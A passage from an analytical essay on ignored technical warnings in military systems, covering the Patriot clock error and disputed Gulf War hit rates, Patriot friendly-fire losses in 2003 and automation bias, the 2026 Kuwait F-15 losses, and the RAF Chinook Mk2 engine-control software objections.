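A usable message needed only a few sentences. It would have included a warning that a Patriot could not track a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous running and lost accuracy well before then. It would also have included an order for every battery to check its running time at once, restart if it had passed eight hours, and restart at least every eight hours until the new software was installed. Neighbouring batteries could also have been told to take turns restarting.

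Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Three restarts a day would have shut a battery down for less than five minutes in total, while installing the new software meant shutting it down for at least an hour or two.

The programme office had almost everything it needed to calculate how long Patriot could run before it would lose a Scud. The Israeli data showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, and the shift grew in proportion to running time. The office's own officials told GAO that Patriot would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, which would take 20 hours. GAO found that nobody at the office had used the Israeli data to work this out.

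The office could also have asked how long batteries were running. Davis described a summary of Scud engagements that another Army office had compiled largely by telephoning units in the Gulf and headquarters at home, so asking about hours would have been practical. A battery guarding an air base against missiles that might come at any time also had an obvious reason to stay switched on.

In the office's defence, crews usually did shut their computers off briefly after several hours, according to The Seattle Times, so the assumption matched ordinary practice. The staff were also busy, with six software modifications during the conflict. According to an Army report, the correction had received no special attention because "no prior related tracking problems had been seen". The lack of reported problems was weak evidence, since American batteries were not recording their data. If the incomplete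 repair arrived with the Gulf software, as Skeel's account suggests, Patriot's earlier record could not have shown the problem either.

The engineers believed the warning and acted on it, but they treated it as a software job that would be finished when the tapes arrived. Until then, only the crews could prevent the error, and nobody told them how. No official had to sign for the risk of running the old software in the meantime, because that requirement was not introduced until 2007.

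### How many Scuds did Patriot hit?

Even a freshly restarted battery might not have stopped the Scud. During the war General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President George Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) gives the Army's official success rates as 96 per cent in March 1991, 69 per cent in May and 59 per cent in April 1992. The last figure combined 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia with 40 per cent in Israel, and it included Scuds that Patriot had supposedly knocked off course without destroying the warhead. The Army had high confidence in a destroyed warhead in only 25 per cent of cases.

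The early claims came partly from the control station's screens. When a Patriot exploded near the point where the computer had calculated the target to be, the crew saw a "probable kill" signal. The computer could not detect whether the target was there or whether the explosion had damaged it. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the signal could appear even when the Patriot exploded at six times the distance needed for a likely kill. Iraq's lengthened Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, and at least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots fired were aimed at debris or false targets.

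Evidence from the ground was little better. For Saudi Arabia, the Army relied on one engineer who spent 24 days there in February and March 1991 and reached the craters days or weeks after the impacts, by which time many had been filled in. His draft report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements and assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone had found damage, although some units had not looked for any. The summary compiled by telephone included cases in which crews reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The officer responsible for it told GAO that he had never meant it as an analysis of Patriot's performance.

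GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) examined the evidence for the 25 per cent of engagements that the Army still counted as successes after revising its assessment. It found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 per cent of engagements, or four of about 44. In the other 16 per cent the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close, with no report of damage on the ground. GAO did not conclude that Patriot had missed the other 40 or so Scuds, only that nobody had the data to tell.

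Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a former Navy adviser, went further in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (1992), telling Congress that the success rate could be well below 10 per cent and possibly zero. In television footage, he counted about 25 Patriots that missed over Saudi Arabia, most by hundreds of metres, and one that clearly hit an object, which may not have been a warhead.

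Postol then tested the claim that Patriot had stopped 80 per cent of Scuds there. With about three Patriots fired at each Scud, that rate requires each Patriot to have a hit probability of 1 − 0.2^(1/3), or about 0.42. At that probability, the odds against one hit and 25 misses in a random sample would be more than 60,000 to 1. These odds are somewhat overstated, because Patriots fired at the same Scud relied on the same radar and could all miss for the same reason. The calculation also depends on whether he read the films correctly.

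Many experts thought Postol could not have determined from television footage how many Scuds Patriot had hit or missed. In GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), specialists from universities, industry and the Army pointed out that television cameras recorded 30 frames a second, against 120 to 250 for the cameras on test ranges. The two missiles' relative position could change by up to 70 metres in the time a camera took to record one image, and a single camera could not measure depth. GAO agreed that the footage could not establish the number of hits or misses, but it did not do its own technical analysis of the films. An uncertainty of 70 metres also does little to explain misses of several hundred metres.

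Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, based his argument on the damage instead. He told the House committee that a Scud warhead could demolish most houses, so the lack of widespread devastation suggested that something had stopped the warheads. But some warheads fell in the desert or the sea, and some Scuds that Patriot never engaged also failed to explode.

Sullivan and colleagues, a panel set up through the American Physical Society, examined the technical objections to Postol's later work with George Lewis and found them "largely wanting". They also reported that Israeli officials credited Patriot with at most one or two warheads over Israel. The Raytheon engineers Stein and Kantelis and the physicist Peter Zimmerman disagreed with the panel. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), they objected that Postol and Lewis counted almost any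 flash on the ground as an exploding warhead, though falling wreckage could also cause one. They accepted eight of the 29 events that Postol and Lewis had scored as failures, because the damage on the ground was extensive. In two others that looked like clear misses on film, they wrote, searchers had recovered Scud debris with Patriot fragment holes or Patriot parts in it. Such debris is good evidence of a hit, though a Scud that has been hit may still carry a live warhead.

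The wartime figures are not credible, but the evidence does not support any exact figure in their place. Postol said that before the war he might have thought 10 per cent a pretty good result against such difficult targets.

### A reputation for success

*Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a study for Congress, describes how the belief that Patriot hit nearly everything, well before anyone checked it, helped to justify money for improving Patriot, larger budgets for the Strategic Defense Initiative and plans for a limited missile defence of the United States. Patriot also had real political value, since its arrival in Israel helped the American government persuade the Israelis not to retaliate. Postol, too, called Patriot a success in that sense.

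The House committee worried that soldiers in the next war might count on Patriot to destroy almost every missile when it could miss almost all of them. It thought Bush and Schwarzkopf had probably not known their claims were wrong.

The Army's public statement on Dhahran in June 1991 did not mention that briefly switching the computer off might have prevented the failure. The public learned this only when the Associated Press obtained documents. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an official Army history, recounts that "a lone Scud got by the Patriot defenses" but does not mention the clock error. It also records that many batteries switched to launching by hand during the war after broken-up Scuds filled their screens with false targets, although the Army later came to trust Patriot's automatic mode.

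## Patriot and friendly aircraft, 1992 to 2026

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. In 2004 John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, told his director that the friendly fire had not surprised him. He had warned in 1992 that the Army would run into problems if it kept using the automatic mode it had come to trust during the Gulf War.

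Hawley then led the laboratory's study of the losses, so the main witness to the warning also became the main analyst of what went wrong. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviewed two decades of human-factors and test reports for the Army. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gave a more personal account that includes the warning.

### A mode designed for nuclear war

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer picks out and ranks threatening tracks but does not fire until an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Semi-automatic mode was a small step beyond Hawk, the Army's previous system, and automatic mode was a much larger one. When Hawley asked an engineer at the prime contractor where automatic mode's rules for engaging targets had come from, the engineer said they came from Safeguard.

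Safeguard was the first operational American system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles. The United States deployed it briefly in the 1970s and gave it up as part of an arms treaty. It was designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and once the crew had permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable, since a country under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error. Friendly aircraft also do not fly at that height.

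Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft may be flying among enemy aircraft, cruise missiles and falling ballistic missiles. Its computer therefore has many more chances to misclassify or misidentify a track. Hawley calls the automatic rules "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, such as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder descending towards a battery. A skilled operator with enough time might work out what the aircraft was, but in automatic mode operators could do little to influence the computer's decisions beyond letting it fight or stopping it.

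The Army included the mode partly because the Safeguard rules already existed, and partly because planners could imagine Cold War battles in which a mostly automated defence would be useful.

### From a ban to a default

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army first issued it to units in January 1984. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of fighting. The studies supported their opponents, at least where the targets were aircraft, and in its first guidance the Army told units not to use automatic mode. In *Controlling armed robots*, a letter published in Armed Forces Journal in 2011, Hawley recalled that this was still the official position around 1985. The early warning had therefore worked, but it changed only the instructions, and the automatic setting remained available to any crew whose instructions changed.

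In the Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for an operator to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, which he attributes to mistakes in track classification and identification, but Patriot did not shoot any down. After the war, the Army was very confident in the system.

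In 1992 Hawley was working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss, Texas, then the home of the Army's air-defence school. He read the research on people and automation and became convinced that the Army was making a mistake. He raised this several times with the people who developed Patriot and its training, and by his account "got nowhere". He wrote an unpublished paper to focus these discussions. *The Human Side of Automation* summarised the research and applied it to air defence. The project ended late that year and he moved on to other work.

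Hawley does not name the people he spoke to or record their reasons, so it is unclear whether they disputed the warning or did not pass it on. They could easily have pointed out that Patriot had just fought a war in automatic mode without destroying a friendly aircraft, and that Hawley was relying largely on research into other kinds of automation.

Over the next decade the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. The Army had once told crews to avoid automatic engagement, but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that official guidance in 2002 made it the default.

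### How a test result became a training problem

The Army's own testers also warned of a more specific fault. A series of operational tests showed that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified tracks, according to Hawley's 2007 report. The developers did not fully correct this in later software, and looked for technical remedies such as better automatic target recognition. Information about the fault did not reach operator training or the written procedures that crews followed. Hawley could not establish whether anyone had told the users, but if someone had, the users did little about it.

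Everyone involved seems to have assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but no test checked whether they could. The Army's test rules classed soldiers' performance under "supportability", along with things like maintenance, and not as part of how well the weapon worked. Human-factors specialists often relied on questionnaires, which are a poor way to find out what operators do not know about a new system.

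When tests did expose problems with crews, officials most often dismissed them as isolated training issues that units or schools could fix later. Hawley found that most of these problems never received attention.

Whether a fault was classed as an equipment or a training problem determined who had to respond. If testers found a fault in the equipment, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan as a condition of release, and an independent Army evaluator followed its progress. If they found a fault in training, the findings went to the Army's training command and to the commands in charge of field units. The evaluator believed it had no authority to demand a plan from these commands, and they did not have to acknowledge the problem. Calling a test result a training issue could therefore sound like accepting it, while leaving nobody obliged to act on it.

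The timing of tests encouraged this. Hawley points out that most serious evaluation takes place just before a formal review, when the design is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to change it. By then, training may be the only thing anyone can still change with the time and money left.

Such a label was sometimes accurate. Patriot crews did need better training, as every later review found. But even an operator trained to question the computer would have needed enough time and information to do so.

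### The Tornado

In March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado. The computer misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. Such a missile would have been aimed at the battery itself, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence without asking anyone. They had less than ten seconds to decide. The Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed both men aboard.

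Failures on both sides contributed to the accident, according to a summary of later inquiries in New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). The Tornado's transponder did not identify it as friendly, and the battery's crew apparently lacked enough training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the accident.

Patriot may not have been in automatic mode when it shot down the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents it was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. This was probably the case with the Tornado, since Hawley says the F/A-18 was lost to an automatic engagement. If so, a rule against automatic mode would not have saved the Tornado, because the operator had the power to refuse the engagement but approved the computer's mistake, perhaps because there was no time to do anything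 else.

In the same war, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after mistaking the battery for an enemy surface-to-air missile system. Nobody died. The incident is not among the 11 engagements because the Patriot was the target.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired at anything. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but keep the computers in automatic mode. The computers could still select targets, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

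Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. At the battalion command post, the tactical director, the officer overseeing several batteries' engagements, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the computer already had a target, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

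The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker to find the target in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker picked up a Navy F/A-18 in the area, and the pilot died. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain they had hit an aircraft.

In two earlier accounts, the 2007 report and a 2011 article, Hawley states that Patriot mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. In the 2017 version, the false track came from interference and the Patriot missile found the aircraft by chance. The difference affects the remedy. If the computer misclassified an aircraft, better track classification might have prevented the accident. If there was nothing at the track's position, someone also needed to ask whether the track was real, for instance by checking whether another radar had detected it. Hawley does not explain the change, but the later version is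 much more detailed.

The Army issued the standby order in response to a very clear warning, but the order created a new hazard by turning a routine instruction about launchers into permission to fire. The Army had added a human decision without making sure that the person making it knew they were permitting the system to fire.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, who could have ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board judged the evidence knowing the track was false, while the director had to judge it during what looked like a missile attack.

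The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations in the war, then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Many ballistic missiles would have landed before a battery could get approval, so Patriot was effectively out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came that Patriot needed to engage.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements involved friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent that Hawley and the Army's generals found unacceptable. This figure does not measure the risk to an average friendly aircraft, because it counts only the occasions on which Patriot fired and leaves out all the friendly aircraft it tracked without firing. With so few engagements, it would also be a poor guide to the next war.

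### What the reviews found

The Army's board put only part of the blame on the crews. According to extracts that Hawley published from secret inquiry reports, the board considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. It criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" and a "blind faith in technology". The Army had encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, so the operators had largely followed their training.

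The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot separately. Most of its report is secret, but Kahn and colleagues summarise the public findings. The board attributed the accidents to a series of human and machine failures that happened to coincide. It thought Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software were poorly suited to the mission. It recommended giving operators more awareness and control of each engagement, and training them on confusing situations that included surprises.

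Hawley became involved in 2004, after Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews alert. Vane described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The study that followed became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train, then briefed Vane that October.

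The team traced the accidents to decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without working out exactly what those tasks would be or whether people could do them. As the computer took on more of the work, the operators' job became supervisory control, which meant watching the system and stepping in when it went wrong, but the Army kept choosing and training them as though they still operated it by hand. The team recommended redesigning the operators' role so that they made the final decisions, and developing crews with much more expertise.

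### The paper from 1992

Some time after the inquiry, Hawley gave his old paper to the senior officer who had led it. A few days later he saw a copy on the desk of a warrant officer who had been one of the inquiry's main technical specialists. The warrant officer asked whether Hawley had really written it in 1992 and told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

It is hard to check how much the paper predicted. The Army Research Laboratory published a version with two more authors in 2005, but only after the accidents and as part of the work on them. Hawley is the only source for the warrant officer's comment, and he recalled it more than a decade later.

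In a 2007 report, Hawley's team considered whether human-factors specialists had noticed such problems and been ignored. The Army official responsible for Patriot's requirements had asked how 20 years of the specialists' work could have missed them. The team went through the available documents and found no discussion of the operators' loss of effective control or of the need for more expert crews. The report describes these as "elephants in the middle of the room" but does not mention that Hawley had warned about them in 1992.

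Both accounts may be true. The 1992 paper was unpublished and came from a different project, so it may never have entered the Patriot files. In that case, the people responsible for raising the problem had not done so, and the person who had raised it had no formal way to make anyone respond. Hawley was also criticising his own profession in 2007, which makes it less likely that he was only trying to prove himself right.

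A manager probably could not have learned from the paper exactly what to repair. Hawley writes that specialists can predict the kinds of mistakes people will make with automation but are bad at predicting when or how often they will happen. He could foresee that crews would trust the computer too much, but he could hardly have foreseen radar interference followed by a misunderstood order. But a general warning was enough to justify keeping the old restriction on automatic mode, giving crews harder training or testing whether they could catch the computer's errors.

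The other reviews support most of Hawley's diagnosis, although some of their findings are public only because he quoted them. The evidence that one paper predicted all of this is weaker. The test results are a better example of a missed warning, because they concerned a specific fault and were in the Army's records before the war.

### The same mistakes in the test of 2006

The Army prepared a large software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the problems found in 2003. It also tried out a new command post for each battalion, the Fire Coordination Center, where a larger team would decide when to fire, much as in the control room of an Aegis cruiser. In doing so, the Army acknowledged that two people in a van could no longer manage the job. Vane's successor, Robert Lennox, asked Hawley's team to stay on, and they served as the human-factors evaluators in the operational test.

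The team became worried well before the test began. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, the test unit completed its scheduled training without reaching the expected level of skill. Many of the weaknesses the team had already described to the Army had returned, including low standards and poor feedback after exercises.

Hawley described the test's simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, as "all-too-frequent". Crews lost tracks, the system matched tracks incorrectly, and network connections between units failed. Many of the human errors resembled those of 2003. Officials also rewrote parts of the test as it went on, which Hawley says is a common way to work around crews who are not ready.

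The test showed that this system and these soldiers were not reliable together, and soldiers with similar training would be using it in a war. The results could not show how much of this was the software's fault, because a poorly trained crew may fail even with a good system, and an easier test script may hide a system's faults. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the current training standard provided.

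Hawley's team then came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, in which units receive a system on the understanding that its remaining problems will be fixed later. The formal request for release mostly omitted the human errors and poor training, and described the system as in good order. The report does not record the Army's decision.

Unlike in 1992, the Army had asked for the warning and given the specialists a place in the test. It also had evidence from two wartime accidents that had killed three aircrew, and the specialists had made their case strongly. Even so, the official who decided on release was not guaranteed to see the problem described plainly in the request, because somebody other than the specialists wrote the summary.

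### What the Army changed

One improvement was a control the Army added called Weapon Safe, which prevents an automatic launch until an operator explicitly agrees to it. This gave commanders the second look they had wanted in 2003, without the confusion over standby launchers. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley called it a step back from fully automated engagements.

Training was harder to change. Hawley's team and the air-defence school built a demonstration course in which soldiers practised difficult cases under expert instructors. It went well, and units could then buy the extra training equipment. But there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Soldiers also kept moving to other jobs before they could become experts. After Patriot's most recent test, Michael Gilmore, the head of the Pentagon's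 test office, had reached the same conclusion as the Army's evaluators, that the system needed more operator expertise than Army training provided.

Part of the reason may be that buying equipment was the easiest recommendation to carry out, since a program office can do that, while a longer course or posting needs the agreement of several large commands.

By 2017, Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Army had added more checks on decisions to fire. Soldiers now trained on incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the computer's track classification and identification. However, their courses were not much longer, and crews still did not stay in the job long enough to become highly skilled. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

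Hawley had also become less hopeful that training could solve the problem. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone who had to watch a nearly autonomous weapon for hours and then correct it within seconds. He said that reliable supervisory control of such a system was in many respects an "unreasonable performance expectation", and that officials often claimed to have kept a human in control when they had little more than "a warm body" at the console.

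That judgement is bleaker than his 2004 recommendations, which relied on better design and more expert crews to give people effective control. It also leaves the Army in a difficult position, because Hawley does not think the Army can do without automation.

### The case for automatic fire

A crew has very little time to respond to a ballistic missile, and an enemy may launch many at once, so operators who have to approve each shot could let some through. Hawley accepts this and thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo. He also warns that crews who trust the computer too little can fail by interfering with it. By his count, all nine missile engagements in 2003 were successful. The Air Force's restrictions after the F/A-18 was lost show the risk of the opposite policy, since a battery that has to wait for permission to fire may be unable to stop an attack.

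The argument is strongest when many missiles are coming and few friendly aircraft are nearby. Conditions in Iraq in 2003 were closer to the reverse. The batteries engaged nine missiles in the whole campaign while allied aircraft flew around them. Commanders could not have known how many missiles Iraq would fire, but they could have planned to change the setting as conditions changed.

The batteries involved in the F/A-18's loss were set to allow automatic fire only against missiles. That setting protects aircraft only if the computer can reliably tell which tracks are missiles, and tests before the war had shown that it sometimes could not. The safety of the Army's policy therefore depended on accurate track classification, which had been treated as something the operators would handle.

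### Army and Navy practice

The Navy had a similar choice to make with Aegis. Both systems let people do most of the work or leave nearly all of it to the computer, as Kahn and colleagues set out:

| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies tracks | Automatic identification mode | Separate sets of rules that the crew can switch on |
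| The computer selects targets and a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special |

The Army and the Navy used these similar tools differently. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and training encouraged crews to trust it. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is set to automatic. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty.

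However, distrust of the equipment does not always make a crew slower to fire. The same manual told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. A sceptical crew following that rule could be as dangerous to an aircraft with a broken transponder as a trusting one.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army relied more on automation and the Navy more on people, and that neither approach removed the risk. They cite the shooting down of Iran Air 655, in which the Aegis computers had the right information but the crew misread it. The contrast is useful, but it cannot show which approach is safer, because ships and land batteries face different threats and have crews of different sizes, and the study does not compare how often each system engaged a target or encountered a friendly aircraft. Its account of Patriot also repeats some of Hawley's arguments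 and wording, so it is not fully independent support for him.

In December 2024, a month after the study appeared, the Navy's Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg also shot down a friendly aircraft, an American F/A-18, over the Red Sea. Its crew had reportedly mistaken the jet for a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both aviators survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's tradition of leaving decisions to people did not protect the aircraft when those people were badly prepared and their equipment did not work.

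### Three F-15s over Kuwait

Early on 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM did not identify the weapon and said the cause was under investigation.

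Many people suspected a Patriot, which Kuwait operates. But within days the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with the first reports, said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine had similar information, and Air Data News said the two reports suggested that a single fighter may have fired three missiles. The defence news site TWZ thought the damage to one aircraft fitted an attack from the air, but could not confirm the F/A-18 account. Janes, the defence publisher, called the account uncorroborated.

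The official record has added little since. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire without giving a weapon or a cause. On 7 December, Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, still attributed the loss only to Kuwaiti air defences. No inquiry has publicly established what shot the aircraft down. The evidence so far favours the fighter, but it depends on anonymous accounts of early findings.

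On 5 March, without waiting for the inquiry, New Lines Magazine cited a "general consensus" that a Patriot was responsible, recalled the accidents of 2003 and presented the incident as a warning about AI in weapons. It also acknowledged the report about the fighter and said the cause might never become public. If that report is correct, a pilot in another aircraft fired the missiles and Patriot's automatic mode had nothing to do with it. Even if investigators found that a Patriot was responsible, they would still have to establish which mode it was in, how the computer had classified the aircraft and what the crew knew. No public document has shown that an engineer or tester had warned about whatever went wrong.

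## Test specialists who objected: the British Chinook and the Australian Taipan, 1993 to 2026

In two helicopter cases, one British and one Australian, official test specialists objected in writing. The British specialists objected to the software that ran the engines, and the Australians to the symbols displayed inside the pilot's helmet. Neither case involves a weapon, but both show how far a tester's formal objection could keep equipment out of service. The armed forces put the equipment into service anyway, and each type of helicopter later had a crash that killed everyone aboard.

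### Engines that only software could control

The Chinook is a large transport helicopter with two rotors and two jet engines. On the Royal Air Force's Mk1 version, a hydro-mechanical system controlled the fuel flow. The Mk2, which entered service in the early 1990s, used a computer system called full authority digital engine control (FADEC). When a pilot called for more power, FADEC sent an electronic signal that increased the fuel flow. Too much fuel could make an engine accelerate out of control, and too little could make it stop.

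Pilots had no mechanical control of the engines and could not override FADEC, the computer that controlled them. If its main channel failed, FADEC could switch to a backup called the reversionary lane, but this was also software, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2*. Boeing, which made the helicopter, classed the software as safety-critical because a malfunction or design error could be catastrophic. It recommended writing the code to level one of DO-178, a civil aviation software standard.

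Britain's Ministry of Defence had its own test centre at Boscombe Down, near Salisbury. Engineers there assessed new and upgraded aircraft and recommended whether each should receive a Controller Aircraft Release, a key step towards declaring it fit to fly. For safety-critical software, they normally required static code analysis, in which specialists examine the code and its documentation without running the program. This analysis, which can involve difficult mathematics, aims to establish that the program does what its designers specified and nothing else.

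Software that nobody can check in this way is a hazard even before it goes wrong. Mechanical parts usually wear out gradually, and engineers can measure the wear, but a software error is present from the first day and has no effect until a particular combination of inputs triggers it. If the code is too disordered to follow, nobody can list those combinations or be sure that fixing one error won't create another. A second engine gives less protection than usual, because its computer may contain the same error.

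### The memo of 30 September 1993

Boscombe Down's superintendent of engineering systems reported the results of the analysis in a memo of 30 September 1993. The contractor, EDS-Scicon, had stopped work after examining 17 per cent of the code because it was finding so many anomalies. The most serious anomalies were classed as category one.

| Where the anomalies were | Category one | Category two |
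|---|---|---|
| Code | 21 | 153 |
| Documentation | 35 | 39 |
| Total | 56 | 192 |
| What the memo considered reasonable | 1 | 3 to 5 |

*RAF Justice*, a 140-page report from Computer Weekly's campaign for the pilots who died, gives a higher total of 485 anomalies. It also lists 56 in category one, so the extra anomalies are probably less serious ones that the memo left out.

The memo called the code's reliance on an undocumented feature of its Intel processor "positively dangerous". Hawker Siddeley, which wrote the software, gave an assurance that the code behaved correctly, but EDS-Scicon was not satisfied, because a later change in how the chip was made might cause FADEC to malfunction. The phrase therefore described a possible future fault, not necessarily one already affecting the engines. More seriously, the superintendent found the software as a whole "unintelligible" and wrote that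 nobody could give an assurance that pilots would keep control of their engines.

According to the memo, there had been too little practical testing to make up for this. All versions of FADEC together had run for less than 100,000 hours, nearly all of it with development versions, some of which were not direct ancestors of the current one. The memo put the relevant testing at less than 100 hours, more than five orders of magnitude too little even for hardware. That implies a standard of at least 10 million hours.

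A 100-hour test could prove little. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate, and the test produced none, the tester could be 95 per cent confident only that they happen less often than about once every 33 hours (100 ÷ 3). The superintendent thought even this calculation was too favourable to the software, because its errors do not occur randomly and a sample of tests cannot predict them. That is debatable, since the situations that trigger an error may arise more or less at random, but FADEC had too few test hours on either view.

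The memo said that Boscombe Down could not recommend release with this version of the software and that a rewrite should be considered urgently. It also said there was no realistic hope that further studies would change this conclusion, and that flight trials certainly would not. An assessment of an earlier development version had ended in September 1990 for similar reasons, so the problem was at least three years old.

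### Release despite the objection

On 12 October, Boscombe Down's chief superintendent sent the memo to the ministry's director of helicopter projects in London as the centre's formal position, noting that the director's staff had in effect heard it already. His covering letter was much gentler than the memo. He acknowledged that the refusal would cause a problem, particularly as going back to the Mk1's fuel system seemed impractical. He promised advice on minimising the risk and asked for any rewritten software to enter service quickly. He added that this assumed the existing software would receive a release "in some form".

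An official who read only the covering letter could have concluded that Boscombe Down expected the helicopter to fly and would help manage the risk. The RAF issued the release, according to Computer Weekly, and the Mk2 began to replace the Mk1.

Some people inside the ministry shared the concern. TechTarget reports that about six weeks before the crash, an assistant director of helicopter projects called the amount of flight testing on FADEC "low" and wrote that the software needed revising to resolve all the safety issues. The pilots were worried too, and on 27 May 1994 Flight Lieutenant Jonathan Tapper asked to keep a Mk1 in Northern Ireland for longer, but none was available.

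### The letter of 2 June 1994

The most forceful objection came from the Rotary Wing Test Squadron, the unit at Boscombe Down that test-flew helicopters. Computer Weekly's *Chinook crash* (2009) printed the squadron's letter of 2 June 1994 to the Chinook project manager.

The squadron reported many engine incidents from a small fleet that had flown few hours. Boscombe Down temporarily stopped flying after an engine flamed out when the crew selected the reversionary lane. Engineers had found a fault in a fuel assembly on an American Chinook. They found none in the British assemblies, but presumed that such a fault was the cause and resumed the trials. After another flameout and an incident in which an engine ran out of control, the squadron stopped using the reversionary lane on trials.

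The earlier incidents had all happened on the ground, but the latest happened in gentle flight, when an engine overheated at least three times and damaged its power turbine so badly that it had to be replaced. The squadron conceded that the risk had not changed since the trials began, because nobody had changed the engine control system. But it now understood the risk much better and considered it unacceptable. The squadron believed that FADEC was now behaving unpredictably, as Boscombe Down had predicted.

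The letter complained that the squadron's recommendations on FADEC had "been ignored". It said that more flying would not be authorised until the faults had been clearly explained and corrected, and that a report of "no fault found" would no longer be enough. It also asked that the RAF be advised, in the strongest possible terms, to stop operating the Mk2. RAF crews were probably at higher risk than the test crews, who could plan their flights around the problem.

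Trials flying had stopped the day before. Shortly before six in the evening on 2 June, a Chinook Mk2, ZD576, left Northern Ireland for Inverness with four crew and 25 passengers, including senior police and intelligence officers. At about six o'clock it flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, a Scottish headland, killing everyone aboard. The letter could hardly have prevented the crash, since its readers had only hours to act and it was not addressed to the RAF, but the memo of September 1993 had arrived eight months earlier.

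### Was the warning sound?

The ministry argued that FADEC had given little trouble. John Reid, the armed forces minister, told the House of Commons Defence Committee in March 1998 that Mk2s had had five engine-control faults in 950 flying hours between May 1993 and April 1994. He called the problems "relatively trivial" and said that none concerned the software. The committee found "no compelling evidence of any fundamental flaws" in the Mk2's design.

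Five faults in 950 hours is one every 190 hours. TechTarget objects that Reid counted only faults covered by the contractor's warranty and left out other incidents. The ministry also weakened its own case because, at the time of the crash, it was preparing to sue the contractor, Textron Lycoming, mainly over defects in FADEC's design. It won a settlement in 1995. Boscombe Down's 1993 findings make it hard to be confident that the company had corrected those defects before the crash.

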